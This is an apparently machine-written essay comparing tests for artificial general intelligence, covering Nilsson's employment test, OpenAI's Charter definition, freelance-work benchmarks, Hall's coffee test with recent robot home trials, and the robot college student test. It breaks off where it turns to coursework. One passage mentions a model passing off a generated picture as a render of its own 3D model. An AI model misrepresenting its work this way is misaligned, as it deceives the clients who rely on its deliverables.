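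In a more direct approach, staff at the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The staff judged the work by the standards they would expect of a colleague. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In an earlier and smaller attempt by one Epoch researcher, AI had failed every task.

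Newer models did not change the result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two named in its title, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. This is probably the closest anyone has come to applying Nilsson's word "acceptably", because the people judging the work would have to rely on it. But the sample is tiny and comes from an unusual employer, and a hotel or an insurance office might be easier or harder to satisfy.

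### OpenAI's definition and Nilsson's test

OpenAI had its own reason to measure economically valuable work. Its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine could meet either this definition or the employment test without meeting the other, though people often treat the definition as a modern version of the test.

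Nilsson wanted machines to do "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", with no stated exceptions, while the Charter requires only "most" of the work. Suppose a program were better than people at all 14 jobs on Nilsson's list that are not mainly manual, but could do none of the others. If each job counted equally, it could do 64% of the list, so it would be an AGI under the Charter but fail Nilsson's test. The Charter's wording does not exclude physical work from the total, but a machine could qualify without doing any if the other work made up a large enough share.

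The Charter sets a higher standard than Nilsson's test, because it requires a machine to do a job better than people rather than just acceptably. A machine exactly as good as the average worker in every occupation would pass the employment test but would not be an AGI in OpenAI's sense. The Charter does not specify which humans the machine must outperform, and doing better than the average translator is much easier than doing better than the best one. GDPval's headline score is looser than the Charter because it counts ties with humans as successes.

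"Highly autonomous" is a useful addition because it rules out the booking program that passes its difficult calls to a person in another country. Nilsson's wording allows that program.

"Economically valuable" is more contentious. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind definitions of AGI, objects that the phrase treats other kinds of work as less valuable, which is a moral rather than technical judgment. Someone who cares for an elderly parent at home does much the same work as a paid home health aide. On a natural reading of the Charter, only the aide's work counts, and Nilsson's test has the same bias.

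The Charter also lacks a list of jobs, a way of weighting them and a procedure for comparing machines with people, so it defines AGI but is not yet an operational test. The lack of a test became important on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI said the model likely marked the onset of AGI, and quotes the Charter's definition as the company's long-standing goal.

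The published measurements do not establish that Astra meets this definition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls it the best model in the world at using a computer and reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software. But an EconoTimes article from October 2026 notes that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own measure of economically valuable work. Astra produced acceptable work for 20.8% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index and passed 42.6% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam. Neither figure is "most", whether the standard is matching people or outperforming them. The Remote Labor Index is weighted towards design and media, so Astra may do better on the economy as a whole, but OpenAI would need a broader sample to show it.

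*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's later announcement of its November models, makes the more modest claim that their professional outputs "match industry standards". Matching those standards would be enough to pass Nilsson's test, but not to meet the Charter's definition.

### What the samples leave out of a job

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index cover only work that a person can deliver as a file. GDPval's occupations include registered nurses, for example, but a model can only do their paperwork, such as writing a care plan, and cannot lift or wash a patient. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index overlap even less with Nilsson's list, since only one of his 22 jobs, computer programmer, clearly matches the kinds of work in the index. This limited coverage alone means that 41.3% is not an estimate of Nilsson's fraction. Hinchcliffe also warns against reading it as the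 share of the world's jobs that will disappear.

New employees also receive training, and none of these scores measures how well a machine learns from it. A trainee bookkeeper makes mistakes in her first week, and her manager corrects them and expects fewer in the second. A model on the Remote Labor Index starts each project with only the brief, the files and its earlier training. The critic agent lets it improve one piece of work, but no evaluator checks whether it then does better on the next project. Nilsson wanted an educable system, and a benchmark could test for one by giving a model a series of similar projects, with feedback after each.

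Workers are responsible for what they deliver. If a human designer had passed off a generated picture as a render of her own 3D model, the client could have refused to pay or left a bad review, whereas GPT-5.5 lost only one project out of 240. In many jobs, a rare serious failure matters more than average performance. A bookkeeper who keeps perfect accounts for 49 clients and invents figures for the fiftieth has a success rate of 98%, but no firm would keep her on. An average score cannot distinguish her from a bookkeeper who makes small, honest mistakes.

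Jobs also last much longer than these tests. In the summer round, a model could spend at most 24 hours on a freelance project, and its next project was unrelated. A meeting planner has to remember in October what she promised a hotel in March, and notice when a new booking conflicts with it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has proposed a test with several days of continuous work, and a few companies have let AI run simulated or real shops for months. Both come closer to the length of a real job, though each covers only one kind of work.

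### Why job losses are a poor substitute

Checking whether employers are replacing people with machines may seem simpler than testing the machines. Freelance platforms would be a natural place to look, because clients there can switch to a machine without dismissing anyone. The Straits Times' *Automation is coming for the gig economy* (2026) describes 2026 as a year of reckoning for Upwork and Fiverr.

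Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA studied ChatGPT's effect on Upwork, using records of 2,259,060 contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarises their results. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. A freelancer's education, job history and ratings also became 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while the hourly rate became more useful.

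The 7% figure does not measure how much of the work machines could do. Some clients may have used a model to do the whole job. Others may have used one to write a rough draft and hired a cheaper editor, or dropped the project because business was poor. A count of contracts does not distinguish between these cases, although the machine's ability is very different in each.

Clients can also save money with a machine that fails most of the time. Suppose a project takes a freelancer 11.5 hours, the median on the Remote Labor Index, and a client needs one hour to check a machine's attempt. If the attempt is bad, a freelancer starts the project from scratch. With a success rate of 2.5%, the expected human time is 1 + 0.975 × 11.5, or about 12.2 hours, so trying the machine wastes time. At 41.3% it is 1 + 0.587 × 11.5, or about 7.8 hours, which saves almost a third. Trying the machine saves time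 once its success rate exceeds 1/11.5, or just under 9%. Demand for freelancers could therefore fall sharply after a machine reaches 9%, although it still cannot do the other 91% of projects.

Demand can also grow as machines improve. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. If a model makes animation cheaper, a tree-care company that could never afford an advertisement may order one and hire a person to finish it. A count of jobs would then make machines look less capable even as they improved.

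## The coffee test: a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out manual work. The best-known test for a machine with a body covers one small part of that work. A robot must enter a house it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. J. Storrs Hall, a scientist who wrote for the Foresight Institute, based the test on a prediction that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had made two years earlier. People usually credit the test itself to Wozniak.

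### Wozniak's remark and Hall's test

In an interview published in July 2007, Wozniak said that intelligent machines were coming, but very slowly. He expected a robot to master a single task at most, and predicted that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a critical reply posted a few days later, quotes his reasons at length. Wozniak argued that a person needs 10 or 20 years to learn everything the job involves, such as finding the kitchen after a wrong turn and recognising what might be a coffee machine. He thought nobody could program these things and a robot would have to learn them, partly by watching people.

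He later became more hopeful. According to Assembly Magazine, he challenged entrepreneurs to build a robot that could walk into his house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup of coffee, and said this should be the goal of some 15-year-old inventor.

The test came out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009, where Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel gathered researchers to plan a roadmap to AGI. Hall writes in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* that the researchers began by looking for tasks that a general intelligence could do but no hand-coded narrow program could. The Turing test was the classic example, but it had a reputation for being too hard and for testing the wrong thing. Hall proposed making coffee in a stranger's house and called it the Wozniak Test.

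The published roadmap, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, includes Hall's test among its scenarios for assessing progress. In another, a machine has to learn a wide range of video games, including some its developers had never seen. In a third, it works through primary-school reading books and takes the same assessments as the children, and in a fourth, it turns a story into a film sequence or describes a film in words. The rest take place in a preschool and a high school. The roadmap gives the total as seven but has headings for only six scenarios, perhaps because the preschool one has two versions, one for a physical robot and one for a character in a virtual world.

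The roadmap, which Hall wrote with eleven others, repeats most of his text but makes a stronger claim about what the test shows. Hall had called the task a *pons asinorum*, or "bridge of asses", the traditional name for an early proposition in Euclid that weak students fail to get past. On that view, passing the test is necessary for general intelligence but is only an early step. The roadmap instead calls the task a "Turing Test" equivalent for an AGI with a body, which suggests that passing would be sufficient.

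Hall's claim is easier to defend, because a robot might be excellent in kitchens and useless everywhere else. Even so, the test is necessary only for machines with suitable bodies, since a program without arms would fail it however intelligent it was.

### From the front door to the cup

Hall's test begins with the robot at the door of a typical house or apartment, where it has to find the bell or knocker, or just knock. When someone answers, it must explain itself and wait to be invited in. It then has to find the kitchen, locate the coffee and the equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room.

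The householder has agreed to the test but has no other connection with the team that built the robot, and no special knowledge of AI or robotics. The robot may ask her questions, and will have to ask some, such as whether she takes milk. She may answer, or point to a cabinet and say that the coffee is in there, but she may not help physically, even if the lid of the jar is stuck.

Adams and colleagues list some of the abilities this would require. The robot has to understand gestures and know when to follow its guide and when to follow directions. It must not bump into people, furniture or pets. It has to respond appropriately if it knocks on the wrong door, nobody is home, or the householder does not want it inside. It should also make do with incomplete equipment. A drip pot works without its top but a percolator does not, and the robot might work this out from basic physics or from what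 it has seen in other kitchens.

Hall thought that coordinating these abilities would be harder than building any one of them. In an ordinary robotics experiment, researchers set up the objects and define the task, but in a stranger's house, he wrote, "the robot has to find the problems as well as to solve them". For instance, nobody tells it that the only clean cup is in the dishwasher.

He left several things open, including how long the robot may take and how many houses it must visit. The number of houses matters a great deal, because a robot that can make coffee in half of all houses has an even chance of passing a test held in one house, but only about one chance in a thousand of succeeding in ten in a row. Hall guessed that a 10-year-old could make coffee in "the vast majority of homes" after a week of being shown how and practising in a variety of homes. Examiners could reasonably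 hold a robot to a similar standard by giving it the same week of practice, then sending it to 20 new houses and expecting it to succeed in 18.

Like Nilsson, Hall had no rule against hidden human help. His ban on physical assistance would still allow a person to steer the robot from another city.

### What the short version leaves out

In the best-known, one-sentence version of the test, a machine has to go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee, which includes identifying the coffee machine, working out what the buttons do and finding the coffee in the cabinet. Goertzel and co-authors called it the "coffee test", and the MIRI essay lists it under that name. Mantic's *Will a robot be created*, a forecasting question about whether a robot will pass before 2029, describes the test similarly and attributes it to Wozniak.

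These descriptions omit the householder, and the robot no longer has to explain itself at the door, find out how she likes her coffee or carry a full cup to another room. A machine could pass without understanding speech, so passing would be evidence of a narrower range of abilities.

The short version is harder in one respect, though, because a robot on its own has to search the cupboards for the coffee, while Hall's robot can ask where it is. In 2009, holding that conversation may have looked like one of the hardest parts of the test. Language models can now do it easily, so the householder would probably be more of a help than an obstacle. Carrying a hot drink past her dog is still difficult, and the short version does not require it.

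### Is general learning the only economical way to pass?

Hall's case for the test depends on cost. He admitted that engineers could hand-code most of the skills needed, and thought that enough talent and money could soon produce any well-specified human skill, such as driving. But he argued that programming the movements for every coffeemaker would be too expensive, because counters, tins and scoops vary so much between kitchens. If the goal were only coffee, it would be much cheaper to build a coffeemaker into the robot. He concluded that the only economical approach was to give the robot general learning skills, which it could also use for "any similar domestic chore". Adams and colleagues repeat this conclusion and infer that the test would be very hard to cheat, but they leave out Hall's admission about hand-coding.

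Whether Hall is right about the cost depends on how the differences between kitchens combine. Suppose there are 40 kinds of coffeemaker, 10 kinds of container and 10 counter layouts, and that programming one routine by hand costs $50,000. Suppose also that a general learner costs $100 million to develop but can then learn each routine with $500 worth of practice. If every combination needs its own routine, the robot needs 40 × 10 × 10 = 4,000 of them. They would cost $200 million by hand and $102 million with the learner, so Hall's argument would hold.

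Good engineers would try to avoid this by programming the parts separately. They would write one routine to operate a particular coffeemaker on any counter, and another to open a particular tin wherever it is. They would then need only 40 + 10 + 10 = 60 routines, which would cost $3 million, so a team that only wanted to pass the coffee test would have no reason to spend $100 million on a learner.

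The learner takes less work than hand-coding if the robot also has to do many other chores. If each chore takes 60 routines, hand-coding takes less work for up to 33 chores, and the learner takes less for 34 or more.

| What the robot must handle | Hand-coded | General learner |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, 4,000 separate combinations | $200 million | $102 million |
| Coffee, 60 reusable parts | $3 million | $100.03 million |
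| 34 chores, 60 reusable parts each | $102 million | $101.02 million |

Real kitchens probably fall between the first two rows, since some routines will carry over from one kitchen to another and others won't. The argument is therefore stronger for a company that wants to sell household robots than for a laboratory that wants to pass Hall's test. A laboratory might not care about economy if passing would make it famous. Examiners could address this by choosing the chore when the robot arrives, so that it makes coffee in one house and changes a light bulb in the next.

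The Charcoal Design reply had already questioned whether complexity makes learning necessary. Garry Kasparov spent his life learning chess, but Deep Blue, the computer that beat him, did not learn the game. Its programmers learned it and wrote down the results. The reply argued that the same approach would work for a task of any complexity "as long as we can fully understand the problem in advance". It gave the example of walking, arguing that robots walked badly in 2007 because people can walk without being able to explain how, and that engineers could program walking once they understood it.

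This is a good objection to Wozniak, who thought coffee-making could not be programmed, but a weaker one to Hall, who thought only that programming it would cost too much. A chessboard is always the same, but nobody can list in advance everything that people keep in front of their coffee. However, engineers can pass the test without understanding every kitchen, as long as they understand enough of them.

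### Robots in homes they have never seen

Hall doubted that any robot of his day could come close to passing. In a later post, *AI: how close are we?*, he mentioned Mahru-Z, a South Korean robot maid, and the PR2, from the company Willow Garage. He expected robots to be usable in another decade and skilful a decade after that.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence tried its π0.5 model in three real homes that were not in the training data. *π0.5* (2025) reports that the robots consistently succeeded in each home at a variety of tasks, including putting items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink.

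Practice in many homes seems to have been important, as Hall had guessed it would be for a child. Physical Intelligence trained other versions of π0.5 without parts of the data. On tests that resembled its training, the full model followed instructions 86% of the time, compared with 66% for a version trained without the data from stationary robots in many other homes.

A year later, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) described a more versatile model that showed the first signs of recombining skills from different tasks, for example to use kitchen appliances that were new to it. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the model did as well as earlier specialist models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. That supports Hall, since the company no longer needs a separate specialist model for espresso.

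The model's success still depended on how people explained the task. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup*, a researcher named Shi recalls an early air fryer experiment in which the robot succeeded only 5% of the time. After the team spent about half an hour improving its explanation of the task, the success rate rose to 95%. Hall's householder is allowed to explain things to the robot, but she knows nothing about robotics and might do no better than Shi's team did at first.

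Figure, another Californian robotics company, has tested robots on whole chores in many more homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes results that the company published in September 2026 for its Helix 2.5 model. Humanoid robots tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, and Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The robots succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour.

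This is probably the best evidence so far about Hall's test, because it covers complete chores in many strangers' homes. But 56% is well short of "the vast majority", and folding towels and making beds involve no hot liquid. Folding is harder than it sounds. In December 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) still described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks that robots had learned.

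### Apple's 91%

Apple's researchers have reported a much higher success rate, but for much simpler tasks. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (Hu, Abuduweili et al., 2026) describes HALO, a system that controls a humanoid robot using cameras and spoken-style instructions such as "sit down". The researchers trained it on about 300 hours of simulated movement in 1,000 computer-generated interiors. They tested the robot in six real home environments that it had never seen and nobody had scanned or mapped.

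The robot attempted six tasks ten times in each home, making 360 trials. It had to complete the task without falling over or getting stuck, and it did so 91% of the time.

| Task | Success in real homes |
|---|---|
| Crouch under an obstacle | 100% |
| Step sideways through a half-open door | 93% |
| Walk to a named object | 92% |
| Crawl under an obstacle | 90% |
| Push a box | 88% |
| Sit on a chair | 85% |

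HALO did not have to pick anything up in these trials. It had trained in simulated living rooms, offices and bedrooms, but not kitchens. The result shows that a robot can move safely around a stranger's furniture, as Hall's test requires, but not that it can use a coffee machine.

Success rates fell when the robot had to do several things in a row. Hu and colleagues tested three sequences in one real home, ten times each, and the robot completed 70% of the trials. In one sequence, it had to crouch under an obstacle, walk to an object and then push a box, and it succeeded in only five of ten trials. In three of the five failures, it finished crouching with its head turned away from the box and never found it. The researchers suggest teaching it to turn around and search, which it would also need to do to find a kitchen.

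Making coffee in a strange house takes many more steps than this, and the failures compound as they do on the Remote Labor Index. To complete a ten-step task nine times out of ten, a robot would need to succeed at each step about 99% of the time. Even that might not be enough, because one step can leave the robot badly placed for the next, as it did with the box. But a robot that detects its mistakes can try again.

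HALO is also a useful test of Hall's expectation that a robot able to learn its way around strange kitchens could learn other chores too. When Hu and colleagues trained it in a single simulated interior, it sat down successfully in 43% of simulated trials in new ones. The figure rose to 81% with 100 training interiors and 84% with 1,000. So HALO learned to handle unfamiliar homes by practising in a variety of them, but it didn't gain the ability to learn other chores by itself, because a person has to write the prompt and design the key poses for every new physical task.

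### General-purpose models at the controls

The robots described so far mostly run on models built for robots. In the autumn of 2026, general-purpose language models overtook such models on benchmarks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of every system designed for robot control. On the five benchmarks that the company has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Robots are still slow, however, and most of the benchmark tasks that use real robots remain unsolved.

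This changes the economics of Hall's argument. In the worked example, the general learner costs $100 million, which a team that only wants coffee will not pay. But OpenAI and Anthropic have already paid to develop general models for other purposes. A robotics team can use one for little more than the cost of practice, so general learning becomes the cheaper option even for a single chore.

The closest parallel to Hall's week of practice is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), in which language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model gets five practice episodes per task and keeps only the notes and code it writes. The evaluators then score it on ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

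GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and Astra made no mistakes playing melodies on a toy piano or doing sums on an abacus. The models did much worse at ordinary housework. Together, they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

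One of the ten tasks is part of making coffee. The robot has to pour water from a kettle through a dripper, getting at least 150 ml through and spilling no more than 5%. It doesn't have to find the kettle or the coffee, or ask anyone how strong to make it. The simulation is also safer than a real kitchen, where a robot may not get all ten attempts if it spills boiling water.

Tests on real machines show rapid progress too. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers a benchmark from the robotics company XDOF. Models control a two-armed robot and get 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done before. XDOF runs these trials at fixed workstations, so the robot never has to navigate to the objects it handles.

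Researchers have also simplified the robot's body to suit the model. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) includes experiments with a real humanoid whose legs and waist stay locked while it uses its hands. The model can open or close each hand but cannot move individual fingers. To make the robot walk, the model sends a command to move forward at 0.15 metres per second for up to 1.5 seconds, and the manufacturer's software moves the legs. Each command covers at most 22.5 cm, so a nine-metre walk from the front door to the kitchen would take at least 40 commands.

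Better robot hands alone would not have enabled the models of a year ago to pass the coffee test. *Can Claude teach me to make coffee* describes a December 2025 trial in which a person acted as the robot's body and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave the instructions. Claude still made three mistakes that it could not recover from without human help. The report estimates that an experienced person would need about seven minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, so Claude made one serious mistake per 2.3 minutes of human work. At that rate, it would have had an even chance of completing about 1.6 minutes of that work without a serious mistake. Newer models may well do much better, but using a person as the body is one way to measure how much of the difficulty comes from reasoning rather than physical manipulation.

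### Who is controlling the robot?

Many videos of robots doing housework are poor evidence because a person may be controlling the machine. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee by remote control to train humanoid robots. Someone who saw only a clip of the robot pouring might think it had already learned to do it.

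Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, says in Dunya News' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* (2026) that "most of the humanoids you see are being teleoperated" or have very specific paths and chores. According to TechCentral.ie's *Robots can pour cocktails and run marathons* (2026), brochures from AgiBot and Matrix Robotics at a robotics conference in Boston claim that their robots can greet visitors and serve them coffee, but engineers there thought that humanoids were still a long way from doing lots of different jobs on command.

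Remote help can also be partial. Physical Intelligence quotes a customer who is pleased that a newer model causes less fatigue for its "remote intervention team". The team presumably steps in only when a robot gets into trouble. In Hall's test, such help would hide the failures that the examiners wanted to see.

Editing is a separate problem, and a continuous take solves only part of it. *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the company filmed a humanoid making a burger and tidying up afterwards without a cut, then sped the video up to four times its normal speed. The single take shows that the company did not join the best parts of several attempts together, but not whether someone was steering the robot, how many earlier attempts had failed or how often the robot had practised in that kitchen.

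The best results from Apple and Figure are more informative because the companies report how often the robots failed as well as succeeded. HALO also runs on the robot's onboard computers, so it can work without an internet connection. Examiners could ask for onboard computing in Hall's test, or let the robot use an online model and record all data sent between them.

The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of household tasks, with a silver medal for cooking and plating a sunny-side-up egg. He told Scientific American that he had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more, but that teams did almost all of them within three months. Those teams could practise the published tasks in their own kitchens, however. Hall's test also announces the task in advance, but the robot has to perform it in an unfamiliar kitchen.

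### Nobody seems to have run the full test

No one appears to have run Hall's full protocol, from the knock at the door to the cup in another room. According to Mantic's forecasting question, no robot has passed even the short version of the coffee test.

Robots have made coffee, but in easier conditions than the test requires. In *Being-0* (2025), a humanoid takes a cup to a coffee machine and gets coffee from it, but the machine is in the researchers' laboratory and the robot has a map. TechSpot describes Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, filling and tamping the coffee for an espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) includes a coffee task in which the cup and beans are already at the machine. The robot places the cup, pours in the beans, operates the machine and picks up the coffee, but it doesn't have to search cupboards or serve anyone.

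The same is true of other kitchen work. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a robot called the SeeLight S1 that fetched bread and heated fried chicken in under eight minutes. It did this in a model apartment in Wuhan, although its maker had also put a first batch of 100 robots into household testing.

Holding the test would not be very hard. Robots already work in strangers' houses. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that uses humanoids for a home cleaning service. The examiners would need perhaps 20 volunteers who had never met the robot's makers, and someone to check that nobody was controlling the robot. They would also have to agree beforehand on a time limit for making the coffee.

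## The robot college student test: earning a degree as people do

Making coffee takes a few minutes, so even Hall's full test covers only a little of what a machine can do. Ben Goertzel, who helped organise the workshop where Hall proposed it, suggested a test that would take years. In a 2012 New Scientist article, *What counts as a conscious thinking machine?*, he wrote that he would recognise an artificial general intelligence when a robot could enrol at an ordinary university, attend classes "in the same way as humans" and graduate. MIRI calls this the "robot college student test" and ranks it as probably harder than the coffee test but easier than the employment test.

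The idea was at least a year old by then. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) mention a "Robot College Student test" in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* A machine would pass it by getting through university while "being judged exactly the same way a human student would".

The 2011 version of the test is about grading, so a machine that skipped every lecture but wrote excellent exams could pass it at any university that doesn't take attendance. The same machine would fail the 2012 version, which is about how the machine takes its classes. This difference hardly mattered when no machine could pass the exams, but it matters a great deal now that language models can.

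### What a degree demands besides exams

In lectures, a chemistry student has to follow the speaker, a diagram on the board and a classmate's question at the pace of the class. In the laboratory, she adds liquid to a flask drop by drop and has to stop when the colour changes. If one of the four members of her project group stops answering messages, she must decide whether to do his share or tell the lecturer. When her supervisor says that the argument in her draft is circular, she has to rewrite it, and should ideally avoid the same mistake in her next draft. She also has to remember what she learned in her first year because she needs it in her third.

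Goertzel's sentence doesn't specify any of this, and people earn degrees in very different ways. The University of London has let people sit for its degrees without attending a college since 1858, so a person can graduate by studying at home and turning up for the exams. In *AGI Intelligence Testing*, Goertzel (2008) had already proposed similar "Online School Tests", in which machines would try to succeed in existing online courses, which they could take without a body.

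The choice of subject matters just as much. A distance-learning degree in philosophy consists almost entirely of reading and writing, while a dentistry student has to drill teeth. Builders allowed to choose the degree would pick philosophy. Examiners could prevent this by picking a degree at random from the university's catalogue once the machine was finished.

Passing the test is not necessary for general intelligence, since most adults have never earned a degree, so its supporters have to argue that passing is sufficient. Their argument is stronger than the same argument for the coffee test, because a degree involves dozens of courses, several kinds of assessment and years of material that is new to the student.

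### From university back to preschool

In the 2008 post, Goertzel wrote that judging partial progress towards an AGI was "a much subtler matter" than recognising a finished one. He proposed a series of "AGI Preschool Tests" for machines at an early stage, which would draw on the theory that people have several distinct kinds of intelligence and on new ideas about testing how a machine learns. *AGI Preschool* (Bugaj and Goertzel, 2009) described environments loosely modelled on preschools, some of them in online virtual worlds, where researchers could teach and test such machines.

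The 2009 workshop took up the idea, and *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* suggests that the preschool might contain a table of blocks, a circle of chairs for conversation, objects to handle, balls to throw and a corner for acting. In one task, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches. Sam leaves, Ben moves the ball to a blue box, and Sam comes back. The machine has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. Another task measures learning directly. The machine learns to build something out of blocks, such as a pyramid, and should learn faster when the teacher explains in words as well as demonstrating.

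The reading scenario is harder than it sounds. Books for beginning readers tell much of the story in pictures, so a machine must match the characters in the text to those in the drawings and work out from a single pose what each is doing. Older pupils must also consider why the author wrote a book, whether it is fair and accurate, and whether it could have been better.

In the high-school scenario, the machine joins a real class as a character on a big screen. It does not have to see or hear, because recording equipment turns what happens in the room into symbols, and staff can secretly do this where the equipment is not good enough. Adams and colleagues call this "finessing" the lower-level skills, so that researchers can study learning without waiting for better cameras and software. The examiners would look at the machine's academic progress, how it approaches problems, surveys of its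 classmates and its effect on how much they learn.

The hidden staff weaken the test because the machine would get some of the credit for their social understanding. If a teacher raises an eyebrow at a wrong answer and a staff member enters "teacher expresses doubt", the staff member has already done the difficult work of interpreting the gesture.

### Why these authors liked a curriculum

Preschool is designed to stimulate seeing, moving, talking, getting along with others and imagining, all in one setting. Researchers who designed tasks from scratch would probably choose ones that suited their own systems. Teachers had already chosen the preschool tasks for other reasons, and child psychologists had developed many ways to measure how well children do them.

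A curriculum is also divided into grades, so a machine far below university level can still show progress. It is also built around learning, since a school assumes that pupils arrive without knowing the material, and each year's lessons depend on the previous year's.

The roadmap's answer to the "big switch" also depends on schools being varied. It recommends a few dozen related tasks in "an arbitrary preschool or textbook rather than specific ones determined in advance".

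The roadmap divides human ability into competency areas, such as memory, reasoning and social interaction, and suggests how to interpret a machine's results across them. Doing well on tasks from 25% of the areas, in several scenarios, would count as "interesting AGI progress". At 50% the progress would be very substantial, and at 90% the machine would be "almost there".

Goertzel co-wrote the roadmap, but in the same year he and Wigmore argued that such intermediate scores might mean very little. Suppose that an AGI needs ten components that work closely together. With eight of them it is badly impaired, and with six it can hardly do anything. Suppose also that for any single task, engineers can build a much simpler program that outperforms the six-component system. A laboratory that is well on its way to AGI will then lose every intermediate test to these simpler programs. Goertzel and Wigmore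 concluded that developers shouldn't worry too much about impressive results along the way. This conclusion is convenient for anyone building an AGI without such results, and they explicitly denied that they wanted to avoid testing their own software.

They put the coffee test and the primary-school reading curriculum among the intermediate tests that narrow programs might pass, and the college student test among the final ones, along with the Turing test. In a 2014 survey of the field, Goertzel still thought that graduating from elementary school or university might be a relatively straightforward sign of human-level AGI, but that measuring partial progress was controversial.

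Language models have since improved gradually and in many school subjects at once, which fits the roadmap better than the ten-component argument. But they did not go through the grades in order. They could pass university exams while robots still had trouble stacking dishes, a task closer to preschool work. As with the driving test, an examiner can therefore infer much less from a school grade about a machine's other abilities than about a child's.

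### Machines that sit exams

In 2011, Japan's National Institute of Informatics launched the best-known attempt to get a machine into university. The Todai Robot project is named after the University of Tokyo, or Todai, whose entrance exam is the hardest in the country. The target date for admission was 2021. Government of Japan (2016) quotes the project's director, Noriko Arai, as saying that the real aim was to show society accurately what AI can and cannot do, and how much white-collar work it might take on. She had not set out to build an AGI. The project used entrance exams because they seemed representative of the intellectual work of Japanese office workers.

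In 2015 the program scored 511 out of 950 on a mock version of the national entrance exam, above the average of 416. Many Japanese universities would have accepted that score, but not the University of Tokyo. A news item reposted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2016) reports that the institute then abandoned its goal, after finding limitations that would make certain questions hard for the program to process. In 2025 a Tokyo start-up, LifePrompt, reported that OpenAI's o1 model had passed the University of Tokyo's exam.

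AI systems began to do well on school science questions a little earlier. In 2016 hundreds of teams competed to build a program that could answer multiple-choice science questions for 13- and 14-year-olds, and the best scored just under 60%. Three years later Aristo, a system from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, scored more than 90% on questions from New York State's exam for that age group and more than 83% on those from the exam for 17- and 18-year-olds. Much of the improvement came from language models. But Aristo attempted only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, and around half the questions on such exams need a diagram.

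GPT-4 took a much wider range of exams. OpenAI's technical report (2023) reported a score of 298 out of 400 on a simulated American bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise, and estimated that this put GPT-4 in the top 10% of candidates. Eric Martínez's *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024) found this estimate too high, because it relied on a sitting with many candidates who had already failed once, and put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates. GPT-4 also got the top grade of 5 on the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit, but it got only 2 on each of the two English exams, which few people who can pass the bar would do.

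### A model does the coursework

A course includes homework, projects and essays as well as exams. Researchers have given language models the work from whole courses to see what grades the models would get, usually because they were worried about cheating.

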